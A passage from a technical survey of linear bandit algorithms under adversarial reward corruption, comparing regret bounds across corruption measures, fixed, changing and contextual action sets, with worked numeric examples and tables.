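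For C∞, Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound from *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019), which they give as d√T + √d·C_ms. Since C_ms ≥ C∞, the bound also holds with C∞ in place of C_ms.

A factor of √d can arise when a learner searches for one good action among many nearly perpendicular ones. At most d vectors in d dimensions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, there are 20,000 unit vectors whose inner products with one another all lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose these are the actions and θ is one of them, picked at random. Then that action has expected reward 1, and every other action has expected reward between −0.2 and 0.2.

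The attacker shifts all of these small rewards to 0 and leaves the good action's reward unchanged. No change is larger than 0.2, so over 10,000 rounds C∞ is at most 2,000. The learner sees only zeros until it plays the good action, and it can try at most half of the actions. With probability at least ½ it never finds the good one, and its regret is then at least 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000, which is at least four times C∞. Without noise or corruption, the learner could have worked out θ from 1,000 plays.

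In general, N such vectors exist with inner products of order √((log N)/d), so the ratio of regret to C∞ grows like √(d/log N). The ratio is only 4 in this example, although √1,000 is about 32, because of the logarithm and the constants.

### Why the learner has to be unpredictable

The bound of √d·C∞ relies on the learner drawing its action at random in each round. If the learner is deterministic, as in the previous section, an attacker can predict each action and so reduce C∞ to C. In the example with 16 unit vectors, the attacker then corrupts rewards only in rounds when the learner is about to play the good action. This lowers C∞ from 400 to at most 50, while the regret is still at least 351.

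Liu and colleagues prove by this argument that every deterministic algorithm has regret of order at least d√T + dC∞ on some problem. The same reasoning applies to a randomized algorithm if the attacker knows its random seed.

The result affects earlier algorithms that are nearly identical. The phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues also computes a design, but then plays each action a set number of times, in proportion to its weight in the design. If the learner makes these plays in a fixed order, the attacker can predict every one. Drawing each action at random from the design gives nearly the same number of plays per action but improves the best possible C∞ term from d·C∞ to √d·C∞.

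Predicting the action does not help an attacker whose budget is measured by C_sq, because C_sq excludes corruption of unplayed actions. Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm from Takemura and colleagues (2021) achieves a regret bound of d√T + √d·C_sq.

### Older bounds in each measure

*Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption* (Li, Lou and Shan, 2019) measures corruption in linear bandits by the worst-action total, C∞. Bogunovic and colleagues report that its bound has a corruption term of order d²·C∞·log T/Δ and a term that doesn't depend on corruption, of order d⁵/Δ² times logarithmic factors. Δ is the gap between the best and second-best corners of a polyhedral action set.

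This bound is good when Δ is large and poor when Δ is small. To compare it with bounds that do not contain Δ, Bogunovic and colleagues look for the least favourable Δ. If every inferior corner is worse by exactly Δ, regret cannot exceed ΔT, so it is also small when Δ is tiny. Holding the dimension fixed and ignoring logarithms, they find that the bound becomes T^(2/3) + √(C∞·T) at best. With T = 1,000,000 and C∞ = 10, this is about 13,200. Their own bound for an unknown C, √T + C², gives 1,100 for the same T and C = 10. They note that the comparison is imperfect because their theorem is for finite action sets.

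When the learner knows C, the bound of Bogunovic and colleagues has a corruption term of d^(3/2)·C, a factor of √d above their lower bound. The extra √d comes from a step of the proof that bounds the error in each action's average reward by C divided by the minimum number of plays, as if the attacker could use all of C on every action at once. Their design keeps aᵀG⁻¹a at or below 2d, so counting each corrupted reward once, with its own weight, bounds the error of the same estimate by 2dC/m. A threshold based on this bound would reduce the corruption term to dC.

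In 2022, He et al. reached dC with uncertainty weighting, a method that also handles changing action sets. That settled the question for C but left a gap for C∞. Replacing C by C∞ in their bound gives dC∞, while the lower bound was √d·C∞. Liu et al. closed this gap in 2024.

| Result | Corruption term | Factor above the lower bound in the same measure | Factor above the lower bound after replacing C by C∞ |
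|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | d^(3/2)·C | √d | d |
| He and colleagues | dC | 1 | √d |
| Liu and colleagues | √d·C∞ | 1 | 1 |

Comparing bounds in a single measure can make a good result look weak. Wei and colleagues list earlier bounds for linear bandits in terms of C∞, including √T + C∞² for Bogunovic and colleagues, next to their own √T + C∞, both for learners that do not know the total. The original paper by Bogunovic and colleagues states the squared term in the chosen-action total, and a linear term is impossible when that total is unknown.

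### What the learner has to know in advance

The elimination threshold contains Z, so the learner needs an upper limit on C or C∞ before it starts. If the limit is too high, the bound increases in proportion. If the limit is too low, the learner may remove the best action and the guarantee no longer applies.

Not knowing C∞ in advance worsens the regret bound by only a logarithmic factor. Wei and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm in parallel, each with a different guess for C∞, and draw one copy at random in each round. A copy with a higher guess tolerates more corruption but learns less efficiently. If a copy does worse relative to the others than its guarantee permits, the learner can conclude that that copy's guess was too low.

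The random draw also limits how much corruption each copy faces. If the learner uses a copy in a tenth of the rounds, an attacker who commits before the draw cannot target those rounds, so the copy faces about a tenth of the corruption on average. According to Liu and colleagues, the method turns any bound of the form β₁√T + β₂ + β₃C∞ for a known C∞ into log T times the same bound for an unknown C∞, so the clean regret is also multiplied by log T.

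No algorithm can guarantee regret of at most d√T + dC for every C without knowing C. The two-world example in the previous section showed that an attacker with a budget of 2R can mislead a learner whose clean regret is at most R. With d = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the guarantee would limit the algorithm's clean regret to 2,000 and its regret at C = 4,000 to 10,000. But the attack with a budget of 4,000 forces a regret of at least 248,000.

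Bogunovic and colleagues conclude more generally that if the clean regret is of order √T, a corruption budget C of the same order can cause regret of order T. A corruption term that depends only on C, apart from logarithmic factors, must therefore grow at least as fast as C².

Knowing the budget helps because the learner can keep playing an action until after the attacker's budget runs out. In the second world, each false reward uses up 0.5 of the budget, so 4,000 units last for 8,000 plays of the attacked action. A learner that knows this can play the action 20,000 times before judging it. If the action really is bad, this test adds 0.25 × 20,000 = 5,000 to the regret, which is of the same order as C. A learner with a clean regret of at most 2,000 therefore cannot run the test.

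A learner that does not know C can guess a value for it. Liu and colleagues guess √T. If C is at most √T, the guess is a valid upper limit on C, and the regret is of order √T for a fixed dimension. If C is larger, the regret still cannot be much larger than T, which is less than C². The regret is therefore at most of order √T + C² in both cases, but this bound is vacuous once C reaches about √T.

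This formula understates the guarantee for smaller attacks. The table shows the bounds for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming expected rewards between 0 and 1.

| Actual C | d√T + dC, with C known | Guarantee with a guess of 1,000 | d√T + C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 260,000 |
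| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | vacuous |
| 2,000 | 30,000 | vacuous | vacuous |

The bound is the same for every C up to the learner's guess, and there is no guarantee for larger C. Guessing higher extends the guarantee to larger C. With a guess of 5,000, the bound is 60,000 for every C up to 5,000, but it is still 60,000 when nobody attacks.

For K unrelated arms and an unknown C, Wang and colleagues prove two bounds, √(KT) + KC² and KC√T. With ten arms and a million rounds, the corruption term KC² reaches T at C ≈ 316, and KC√T reaches it at C = 100.

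Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm starts with a high guess, so it removes few actions in the early epochs, and lowers the guess as the epochs get longer. Late in the run, the attacker may have enough budget left to make the algorithm remove the best action, but by then the epochs are so long that this can only happen if some remaining action is nearly as good. The resulting loss adds C² to the bound for a known C.

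The theorem requires C to be at most √T/(4d(log log d + 18)·log T). For d = 10, this limit is below 0.1 at a million rounds and reaches 50 only after more than a trillion. The paper also mentions a version that holds for any C, but it only moves the large factors from the condition on C into the bound, as a corruption term of C²d²(log T)².

Bogunovic and colleagues used much smaller constants in their experiments, so the theorem does not directly cover the results. They used 50 actions in five dimensions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150, which is below √T = 200. The comparison included two standard algorithms with no protection against corruption, LinUCB, which plays the action with the highest plausible reward, and Thompson sampling, which plays the best action for a randomly drawn plausible θ.

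The final regret, averaged over ten runs, was similar for all the algorithms. In the two worst runs, however, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing linearly, while that of the robust algorithm levelled off. The attacks were simple, such as reversing the sign of θ in the observed rewards, and a stronger attack might have done more damage.

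## How to compare bounds when the true rewards also change

Phased elimination permanently discards an action once it looks clearly worse than another, which is safe only if θ never changes. In an adversarial linear bandit, where θ_t can change every round, an action that was poor early on may be the best over the whole run. Without corruption, the best achievable regret against a*, the best single action in hindsight, remains about d√T.

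### Why corruption is not just another change in θ_t

Liu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that copes with any sequence of θ_t can't handle corruption by treating it as part of θ_t. A change in θ_t alters the rewards by a linear function of the action, while the corruption ε_t can be any function of the action.

For example, a linear bandit might have the actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), each with a true reward of 0.4. An attacker lowers only the third reward, to 0.1. Any θ_t that gives the first two actions a reward of 0.4 also gives 0.4 to the third, their midpoint, so no θ_t produces these observations.

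Suppose instead that the corruption is linear, ε_t(a) = a·c_t for some vector c_t chosen before the draw. The learner then faces an ordinary adversarial problem with reward vectors θ_t + c_t, on which a standard algorithm has regret of about d√T. Measuring regret on the true rewards adds at most 2C∞, as in the 2018 model, so the total is at most about d√T + 2C∞ without any defence against corruption. The difficult cases are nonlinear corruption and attackers who choose the corruption after seeing the draw.

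### How a rarely played action magnifies corruption

Algorithms for changing rewards keep a probability p_t(a) for every action and update it after each round. They estimate θ_t from a single observed reward r_t:

θ̂_t = G_t⁻¹ a_t r_t, where G_t = Σ_a p_t(a)·a·aᵀ.

This is one term of the estimate used in phased elimination, with p_t in place of the G-optimal design. The design keeps aᵀG⁻¹a at most d for every action. The distribution p_t does not guarantee this bound, because it puts less probability on actions that look bad, and aᵀG_t⁻¹a can then be as large as 1/p_t(a).

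Suppose the learner has two actions, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and plays action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 2 with probability 0.01. It estimates action 2's reward as r/0.01 = 100r if it plays action 2 and observes a reward r, and as 0 if it plays action 1. The estimate is right on average, since 0.01 × 100r = r.

An attacker who sees the draw can subtract 0.5 only when the learner plays action 2, which happens in 1% of rounds. Each time, the estimate for action 2 falls by 50, or 100 per unit of corruption. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner plays action 2 about ten times. A chosen-action total of C = 5 then lowers the summed estimate by 500, as much as if the action had been worse by 0.5 in every round. If the true rewards are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.75 for action 2, action 2 appears to have a reward of 0.25. A learner that keeps playing action 2 in only 1% of rounds has a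 regret of about 248.

An attacker who commits before the draw has to plan the same change in all 1,000 rounds, which makes C∞ = 500. Each round's change has no effect with probability 0.99 and is magnified 100 times with probability 0.01, so each unit of C∞ shifts the estimate by one unit on average.

The cancellation is complete here because the actions are perpendicular, but some of the magnification can remain for other action sets. Let s_t(b) = √(bᵀG_t⁻¹b), and let e_t be the largest change to any action in round t. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who commits in advance shifts the estimate for action b by at most e_t·s_t(b) on average. Since s_t(b) is at most 1/√p_t(b), the factor for an action with probability 0.01 is at most 10, compared with 100 for the attacker who waits.

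### How the exploration bonus decides the measure

This remaining bias does the most harm when the learner seldom plays the best action. The learner can compensate by adding an exploration bonus to the estimated reward of actions with a large s_t. The form of the bonus determines whether the regret bound contains C_sq,∞ or C∞.

Zimmert and Lattimore (2022) added a bonus of α·s_t(a)² in every round, where α is a constant. They designed it for uncorrupted problems, to obtain bounds that hold with high probability. For the best action, the bonus offsets the bias, leaving

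e_t·s_t(a*) − α·s_t(a*)² ≤ e_t²/(4α),

whatever the value of s_t(a*). The bonus also has a cost, because it favours actions for being uncertain and not for being good. The average of s_t(a)² over the learner's own draws is always d, so this cost is αd per round. Over the run, corruption and bonus together add at most

(1/(4α))·Σ_t e_t² + αdT.

The best choice of α makes this √(dT·Σ_t e_t²), which equals √d·C_sq,∞. The e_t are squared because the bonus has to offset the bias separately in each round. The factor T appears because the bonus adds to the regret in every round, even when nobody attacks.

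Liu and colleagues obtain √d·C∞ by paying only when the uncertainty in some direction reaches a new high. They keep a matrix B_t that is at least as large as every G_τ⁻¹ up to round t, in the sense that aᵀB_t a ≥ s_τ(a)² for every vector a. In round t, the bonus for action a is α·aᵀ(B_t − B_{t−1})a. These increments add up to α·S² for the best action, where S² = a*ᵀB_T a*. No s_t(a*) exceeds S, so the total bias is at most C∞·S, and

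C∞·S − α·S² ≤ C∞²/(4α).

The learner now offsets the bias of the whole run at once, which replaces the sum of squares by the square of a sum.

This bonus also adds much less to the regret bound. In one dimension, G_t is a single number, the average squared length of the learner's action, and B_t is the largest value of 1/G_t so far. The bonus adds α·G_t·(B_t − B_{t−1}) in round t, which is zero unless B_t rises. When B_t rises, G_t = 1/B_t, so the bonus adds α(1 − B_{t−1}/B_t), which is at most α·ln(B_t/B_{t−1}). Suppose G_t starts at 1 and later falls to 0.01, so that B_t rises from 1 to 100. The first round adds α, so the total is at most α(1 + ln 100), or about 5.6α, however long the run is. The earlier bonus adds α in every round, or 10,000α over 10,000 rounds.

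In d dimensions, B_t corresponds to an ellipsoid that grows just enough to contain the one for G_t⁻¹, which adds a total of about αd, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing α to balance αd against C∞²/(4α) gives √d·C∞.

The difference is large for brief attacks. In the earlier example of an outage that shifts all rewards by 0.5 for 100 of 10,000 rounds, C_sq,∞ was 500 and C∞ was 50, so with d = 16 the corruption term falls from 2,000 to 200.

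The complete algorithm uses follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which in each round chooses the distribution that maximizes the total estimated reward minus a penalty for concentrating too much on a few actions. Its regret is Õ(d√T + √d·C∞), the same as for a fixed θ. The opponent may leave θ_t unchanged, so the fixed-θ lower bounds also apply here, and this rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

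However, the bonus in round t depends on p_t, which itself depends on the bonus. A solution to this circular problem always exists but may be slow to compute. Liu and colleagues also give a version that avoids the circularity and has a corruption term of d·C∞, up to logarithmic factors.

### Limiting the weight of every observation

The bound e_t·s_t(b) assumes that the attacker chooses the corruption before the learner draws a_t. If the attacker sees a_t first, the weight of one false reward in the estimate for b can reach s_t(b)·s_t(a_t). A bonus for b can cover s_t(b) but not s_t(a_t), because the attacker chooses to corrupt rounds in which a_t is a rare action.

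Forced exploration alone does not limit the effect of corruption enough. The FTRL algorithm above draws from a G-optimal design with probability d/√T, which limits every weight to √T. One unit of corruption could still shift an estimate by √T, which suggests a multiplicative term √T·C.

For the chosen-action total, Liu and colleagues instead change how the learner draws its actions. The average of s_t(a_t)² is always d, but in the two-action example the value is usually near 1 and, on rare draws, 100. The learner can avoid such outliers by drawing from a continuous distribution over all points between the actions. It can play a point between two actions by choosing one of them at random. The density is proportional to the exponential of a multiple of the total estimated reward, and such densities rarely produce draws far outside their typical spread. The learner redraws any point whose s_t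 exceeds √d by more than a logarithmic factor.

Combining this sampling method with the growing matrix worsens the regret bound. The bonus is quadratic in the action, so the algorithm has to run over matrices with (d+1)² entries instead of vectors with d entries. This increases one term of the bound from d/η to d²/η, where η is the learning rate. Another term is of order ηdT, so with the best η their sum is of order √(d³T) instead of d√T. The full bound is Õ(√(d³T) + dC). The algorithm is also unlikely to run in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time variant has the much weaker bound d³√T + d^(5/2)·C.

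Di and Gu remove the extra √d from the clean term. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, gives each action a a number R_t(a), its radius, which never decreases during the run. It divides the weight of each observation by the radius of the action played and adjusts the matrix so that the estimates remain correct on average:

weight of a_t in the estimate for b = bᵀW_t⁻¹a_t / R_t(a_t), where W_t = Σ_a (p_t(a)/R_t(a))·a·aᵀ.

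The algorithm keeps aᵀW_t⁻¹a at or below R_t(a)² for every action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weight is then at most R_t(b)·R_t(a_t)/R_t(a_t) = R_t(b). A false reward can therefore shift the estimate for b by at most R_t(b) per unit of corruption, no matter which action the attacker waits for before corrupting the reward.

Radii can still be large. For the two perpendicular actions, ignoring the paper's change of coordinates, aᵀW_t⁻¹a equals R_t(a)/p_t(a), so the radius of action 2 must be at least 1/0.01 = 100. But the learner now knows the most that the attacker can distort each estimate and can add a matching bonus. A further adjustment to the weights raises the limit from R_t(b) to 3R_t(b), so the algorithm adds at least 3C·R_t(b) to the total score of action b. With C = 5, action 2 gets a bonus of at least 1,500, three times the damage of 500 in the example. Corruption therefore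 cannot keep a good action's probability low just by making the action look bad.

The bonus adds only a limited amount of regret, for the same reason as the growing matrix. Each increase in the radius adds regret proportional to p_t(a) times the size of the increase. If the radius is 1/p_t(a) and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, these products add up to at most ln 50, about 3.9. Across all directions the sum is of order d up to logarithms, and multiplying it by the coefficient 3C gives a corruption term of order dC.

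For K actions, the regret of CRW-FTRL is Õ(√(dT log K) + dC). To cover infinite action sets, Di and Gu run the algorithm on a fine grid, which gives Õ(d√T + dC) and matches the fixed-θ rate. With d = 10 and a million rounds, their bound on the grid size is about 10⁶³ actions, so the result shows what is statistically possible but does not provide a practical method. Even with few actions, each round requires solving an optimization problem, and they have no efficient solver with guarantees for it. The algorithm also requires C as an input.

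Their theorem gives explicit constants. With d = 10, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is about 1.97 million when C = 0, and each unit of C adds about 1,100. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2 million, and the bound becomes vacuous at C = 28. The bound is more useful at 100 million rounds, where it is about 24 million and the maximum possible regret is 200 million.

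The proof is also worth checking independently. Di and Gu report that the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and carried out the detailed derivations. Di and Gu audited the proofs and take responsibility for them.

The table gives the bounds for two attacks with d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, omitting constants and logarithms. In the outage, all rewards are off by 0.5 for 2,000 rounds, so C = C∞ = 1,000 and C_sq,∞ ≈ 22,361. In the targeted attack, one action is off by 0.5 in every round and the learner plays it 2,000 times. C is again 1,000, but C∞ and C_sq,∞ are both 500,000.

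| Method | Bound | Outage | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus in every round | d√T + √d·C_sq,∞ | 80,711 | 1,591,139 |
| Growing matrix, Liu and colleagues | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,162 | 1,591,139 |
| Continuous sampling, Liu and colleagues | √(d³T) + dC | 41,623 | 41,623 |
| Polynomial-time variant, Liu and colleagues | d³√T + d^(5/2)·C | 1,316,228 | 1,316,228 |
| Radii on a grid, Di and Gu | d√T + dC | 20,000 | 20,000 |

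### Corruption that must be linear in the action

Another line of work uses a narrower measure of corruption. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms are designed to achieve regret of order √T when an opponent changes θ_t and of order log T when θ is fixed, without being told in advance which case applies. Corrupted problems lie between these two cases. Lee and colleagues (2021) gave the first best-of-both-worlds algorithm for linear bandits.

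In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, the corrupted vector is θ_t = θ + c_t, and the corruption level C bounds the sum over rounds of the largest |a·c_t| over actions a. This is the worst-action total restricted to linear corruption functions. If the actions are linearly independent, the restriction still allows every attack that could be planned before the draw, because some vector c_t produces any given set of changes to the actions' rewards. With more actions than dimensions, it excludes some attacks, such as the one on (½, ½) above.

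Earlier bounds of this type have the form

d·log T/Δ_min + √(C·d·log T/Δ_min),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. The paper's own algorithm for finite action sets, IA-FTRL, replaces the first term by c*·log K·log T. The number c* measures the least regret a learner must incur to tell the best action from the others, and it can be far smaller than 1/Δ_min if some actions are very informative. The corruption term is of order √(d·log K)·√C/Δ_min^(129/256), and the algorithm does not need to know C.

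The bound also contains a remainder that does not depend on T or C. In the proof, one component of this remainder is 24e²K(16d + √(d/log(eK)))⁷, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ for d = 10 and K = 1,000. The algorithm's other guarantee, of order √(dT·log K), is therefore smaller for any realistic run.

The corruption term cannot be reduced to √(c*·C), even though c* can replace 1/Δ_min in the first term. The *Best-of-Both-Worlds* paper proves this with a family of problems in which c* stays bounded while Δ_min becomes arbitrarily small. For large enough C and T, every learner has regret of at least order min{√T, √(C/Δ_min)} on some corrupted version of one of these problems. The exponent 129/256 in the upper bound is slightly larger than the ½ in this lower bound, a difference of a factor of 1.02 when Δ_min = 0.01.

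A √C term is not always possible with infinitely many actions. The paper's upper bound for such sets requires each action's gap to be at least proportional to its distance from the best action. A disc, for example, fails this condition because the gap shrinks with the square of the distance. For one fixed set in the plane that fails the condition, every learner has regret of at least order C^(2/3) when C is about √T.

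*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* computes regret on the corrupted vectors θ_t, not on θ, so these square roots do not contradict the linear lower bounds for corruption. In the earlier attack with C = 487.5, the rewards shift by up to 0.04875 in each of 10,000 rounds. If the better of two perpendicular actions loses this amount and the other gains it, the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0025, which is too small to detect reliably in ordinary noise. A learner that plays each action half the time has a regret of 500 on the true rewards but only 12.5 on the corrupted ones.

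The square root itself comes from counting regret this way. Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner plays a suboptimal action. Its regret on the corrupted rewards is at least Δ_min·N − 2C, so N is at most (Regret + 2C)/Δ_min. If an algorithm also guarantees regret of at most √(A·N) for some A, then substituting for N and solving gives

Regret ≤ A/Δ_min + √(2AC/Δ_min).

With A of order d·log T, this has the form of the earlier bounds.

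No algorithm can have a corruption term of order √C when regret is measured on the true rewards. In the earlier example with actions 1 and −1, an attacker who sets all rewards to zero for C rounds forces a regret of at least C. This attack is linear, with c_t = −θ. When regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, those C rounds add none, because both actions earn zero.

Adding 2C to a best-of-both-worlds bound converts it to true rewards, so it can be compared with the bounds in the table. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000, Δ_min = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the term √(C·d·log T/Δ_min) is about 3,717 and the conversion adds 20,000. The sum, about 23,717, is smaller than √d·C∞, which is 31,623 when C∞ is also 10,000. However, the √d·C∞ bound also covers an attacker who lowers one action's reward without changing the rewards of related actions.

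## How to compare bounds when the actions on offer change

In a linear contextual bandit, θ stays fixed but the action set A_t can differ in every round, so the learner may never be able to replay an action to check an old reward. This rules out phased elimination, which plays the same few actions repeatedly. The usual alternative is to fit θ to all past rewards by regression and choose optimistically among the available actions, but corrupted rewards then stay in the estimate for the whole run.

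### A hundred false rewards and 9,900 small actions

Wei and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which this does lasting damage. The learner uses OFUL, a standard algorithm that, like LinUCB, plays the action with the highest plausible reward. It estimates θ by

θ̂_t = Λ_t⁻¹ Σ_i a_i r_i, where Λ_t = λI + Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ.

The sums run over the rounds before t, and λ is a positive constant.

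Let θ = 1 and T = 10,000, with no noise. In the first 100 rounds, the available actions are 1 and −1, and the attacker reports rewards as if θ were −1. In all later rounds, the rewards are uncorrupted, but the only available actions are 0.1 and −0.1.

θ̂_t has the same sign as Σ a_i r_i. Each corrupted round adds −1 to this sum, whichever action the learner plays, and each uncorrupted round adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over the last 9,900 rounds the sum rises from −100 to −1, so the estimate is negative from round 2 to the end and the learner keeps choosing the wrong sign. It loses 2 in each of rounds 2 to 100 and 0.2 in each of the last 9,900 rounds, or 2,178 in total.

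Widening the learner's confidence set (the range of values of θ that it considers plausible) to allow for corruption doesn't help here. The range is centred on θ̂_t and the two actions have the same length, so widening it raises the highest plausible reward of each action by the same amount, and the learner still chooses according to the sign of θ̂_t.

Actions of size 0.1 are the worst for the learner. If n corrupted rounds are followed by actions of size s, the learner takes n/s² rounds to recover and loses 2s in each, for a total of 2n/s. Smaller actions make recovery longer but reduce the loss per round, and the run ends after T rounds in any case. The total loss peaks near s = √(n/T), where it is about 2√(nT). For n = 100 this is 2,000, the same order as √(nT) = 1,000.

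When the learner plays −1, the true reward is −1 and the reported reward is +1, a deviation of 2. Both C and C∞ are therefore 200, twice the number of corrupted rounds. The squared total C_sq is √(10,000 × 100 × 4) = 2,000, which is ten times C and close to the actual regret.

This general pattern explains the √(CT) in the analysis by Wei and colleagues. If no deviation exceeds 1, C_sq is at most √(CT), and with deviations of up to 2 it is at most √(2CT), which the example attains. A bound in C_sq therefore permits regret of order √(CT) when the attacker packs all the corruption into a few rounds. Seeing the learner's action doesn't help the attacker in the example, so randomizing between the two signs would not repair the estimate.

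### Why regression leads to a squared total

Corruption shifts the estimated reward of an action b by

Σ_i (bᵀΛ_t⁻¹a_i)·ε_i(a_i).

Let u_t(b) = √(bᵀΛ_t⁻¹b) be the learner's uncertainty about b. After n plays of a unit-length action, its uncertainty is at most about 1/√n. The squared weights (bᵀΛ_t⁻¹a_i)² sum to at most u_t(b)², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the shift by

u_t(b)·E, where E = √(Σ_i ε_i(a_i)²).

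OFUL allows for an error of β·u_t(b) due to noise, where the confidence radius β is of order √d. To allow for corruption as well, it can add E to β. In the example, E is 20.

The regret in round t is at most twice the radius times u_t(a_t). For any sequence of action sets, the squares of the uncertainties u_t(a_t) sum to at most about d, up to logarithms. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the sum of the uncertainties themselves by √(dT). The extra radius adds regret of order

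E·√(dT) = √d·C_sq.

The factor T in C_sq comes from this second step, because a learner with a wider radius explores more in every round, including the uncorrupted ones. Neither step depends on when the attacker acts, so the bound only has to include the changes to the played actions.

A cruder argument applies the triangle inequality to the shift and bounds the uncertainty of each past action by a constant. This adds a multiple of C to the radius instead of the much smaller E. In the example, the radius would grow by 200 instead of 20. He et al. trace a regret term of order C√T in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) to this step.

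Several published bounds use squared totals. Wei and colleagues list √T + C_sq,∞, omitting factors of d, both for an algorithm by Foster and colleagues (2020) and for their own combination of OFUL with model selection. Foster and colleagues designed their algorithm for a linear model with an unknown error of at most ρ per round, where its regret is d√T + √d·ρT. The algorithm of Takemura and colleagues (2021) also addresses misspecified models with an unknown error. When the error is constant, C and C_sq are equal, so squaring does not make the bound larger, and the factor √d improves on d.

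### Uncertainty weighting

He and colleagues replace the factor C√T by an additive term without needing to revisit old actions. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives the reward in round t the weight

w_t = min{1, α/u_t(a_t)},

where α is a constant that the learner sets in advance. The regression now uses

Λ_t = λI + Σ_i w_i a_i a_iᵀ and θ̂_t = Λ_t⁻¹ Σ_i w_i a_i r_i.

A reward gets full weight only when the learner's uncertainty about the action is at most α. The algorithm limits how much any reward can change an estimate based on little data, without trying to detect which rewards are false.

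The limit follows directly from the weight. The corruption in round i moves the estimate, measured in the units of the confidence radius, by at most w_i·u_i(a_i)·|ε_i(a_i)|. More data can only reduce the uncertainty about a_i, so this remains true in all later rounds. Since w_i·u_i(a_i) is at most α, the total effect is at most αC. The confidence radius for unit noise is therefore of order

√d + αC,

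plus a constant for λ, and again up to logarithms.

Down-weighting slows learning, and the regret bound has to account for this. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties sum to at most √(dT), as before. In the other rounds w_t = α/u_t, so u_t = w_t·u_t²/α. The weighted squares w_t·u_t² sum to about d at most, so these uncertainties sum to at most about d/α. Multiplying the radius by both sums gives

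(√d + αC)·(√(dT) + d/α) = d√T + αC√(dT) + d^(3/2)/α + dC.

The second term grows with α and the third shrinks. With α = √d/C, the second equals d√T and the third equals dC, so the regret is Õ(d√T + dC). The table shows how much the choice of α matters for d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| α | d√T | αC√(dT) | d^(3/2)/α | dC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
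| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 316 | 316,228 | 10,000 | 336,544 |
| 0.00316 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 316,228 | 316 | 10,000 | 336,544 |

The best α is small, so the learner gives reduced weight to rewards from a new action for a long time. With λ = 1, the first reward on a new unit-length action has a weight of about 0.003. If the learner plays only that action, the rewards reach full weight after roughly 200,000 plays.

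In one dimension, the uncertainty about an action a is |a|/√Λ_t, so a down-weighted observation adds w_t·a² = α·|a|·√Λ_t to Λ_t. This contribution is proportional to |a|, rather than to a² as in ordinary regression. An action of size 0.1 therefore counts about a tenth as much as an action of size 1, compared with a hundredth in ordinary regression.

In the earlier example, with C = 200, λ = 1 and α = 0.01, the estimate turns positive after about 740 rounds with small actions, compared with 10,000 for ordinary regression. Regret falls from 2,178 to about 350. He and colleagues' formula gives this value of α when the noise scale and the limit on |θ| are both 1. More generally, offsetting n false rewards on unit actions takes on the order of n/s rounds with actions of size s. Each of those rounds adds 2s to the regret, so the total is of order n and, unlike with ordinary regression, doesn't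 grow as s shrinks.

But the weighted bound is not always smaller. The next table uses d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, with expected rewards between 0 and 1. A slightly wrong model is off by 0.005 for every action in every round, so C = C∞ = C_sq = 5,000. A short attack changes every reward by 1 for 1,000 rounds, so C = C∞ = 1,000 and C_sq ≈ 31,623.

| Method | Bound | Wrong model | Short attack |
|---|---|---|---|
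| Triangle inequality, Zhao and colleagues | d√T + dC√T | vacuous | vacuous |
| Regression with E added to the radius | d√T + √d·C_sq | 150,000 | 416,228 |
| Uncertainty weighting, He and colleagues | d√T + dC | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Robust VOFUL, Wei and colleagues | d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞ | vacuous | vacuous |

For the wrong model, the squared total gives a bound four times smaller, because the errors affect more than T/d = 10,000 rounds, the same threshold as for fixed actions. A learner with reliable limits on both C and C_sq can compute the two bounds and run the algorithm with the smaller bound. He and colleagues left open whether their algorithm can match both the better rate for misspecified models and the rate for concentrated attacks.

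The last row of the table gives the first additive bound for this problem, but its powers of d make it hard to use. Even with d = 10 and no corruption, the bound exceeds T until T reaches a billion. The algorithm must also search the intersection of exponentially many confidence sets, whereas CW-OFUL updates its regression in closed form.

CW-OFUL needs an upper limit on C to set α. Guessing √T preserves the clean rate d√T but gives no useful guarantee when C exceeds √T, which is the same drawback as for fixed action sets.

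Tolerating more corruption would worsen clean performance. He et al. show that if an algorithm guarantees clean regret of at most R, a chosen-action budget of order R/d can force its regret to be of order T. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, an algorithm with a clean guarantee of d√T = 10,000 can therefore be forced into regret of order T once C is of order 1,000, which is also where the guess of √T stops working. This result extends the earlier two-action argument, which needed a budget of 2R, and reduces the budget needed by a factor of order d.

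### Why a lie counts for more when the noise is low

So far every honest reward has been about equally noisy. If the noise level σ_t varies and the learner knows it, weighted least squares gives each observation the weight 1/σ_t². This is the same as dividing the whole equation for round t by σ_t:

r_t/σ_t = (a_t/σ_t)·θ + ε_t(a_t)/σ_t + noise of variance 1.

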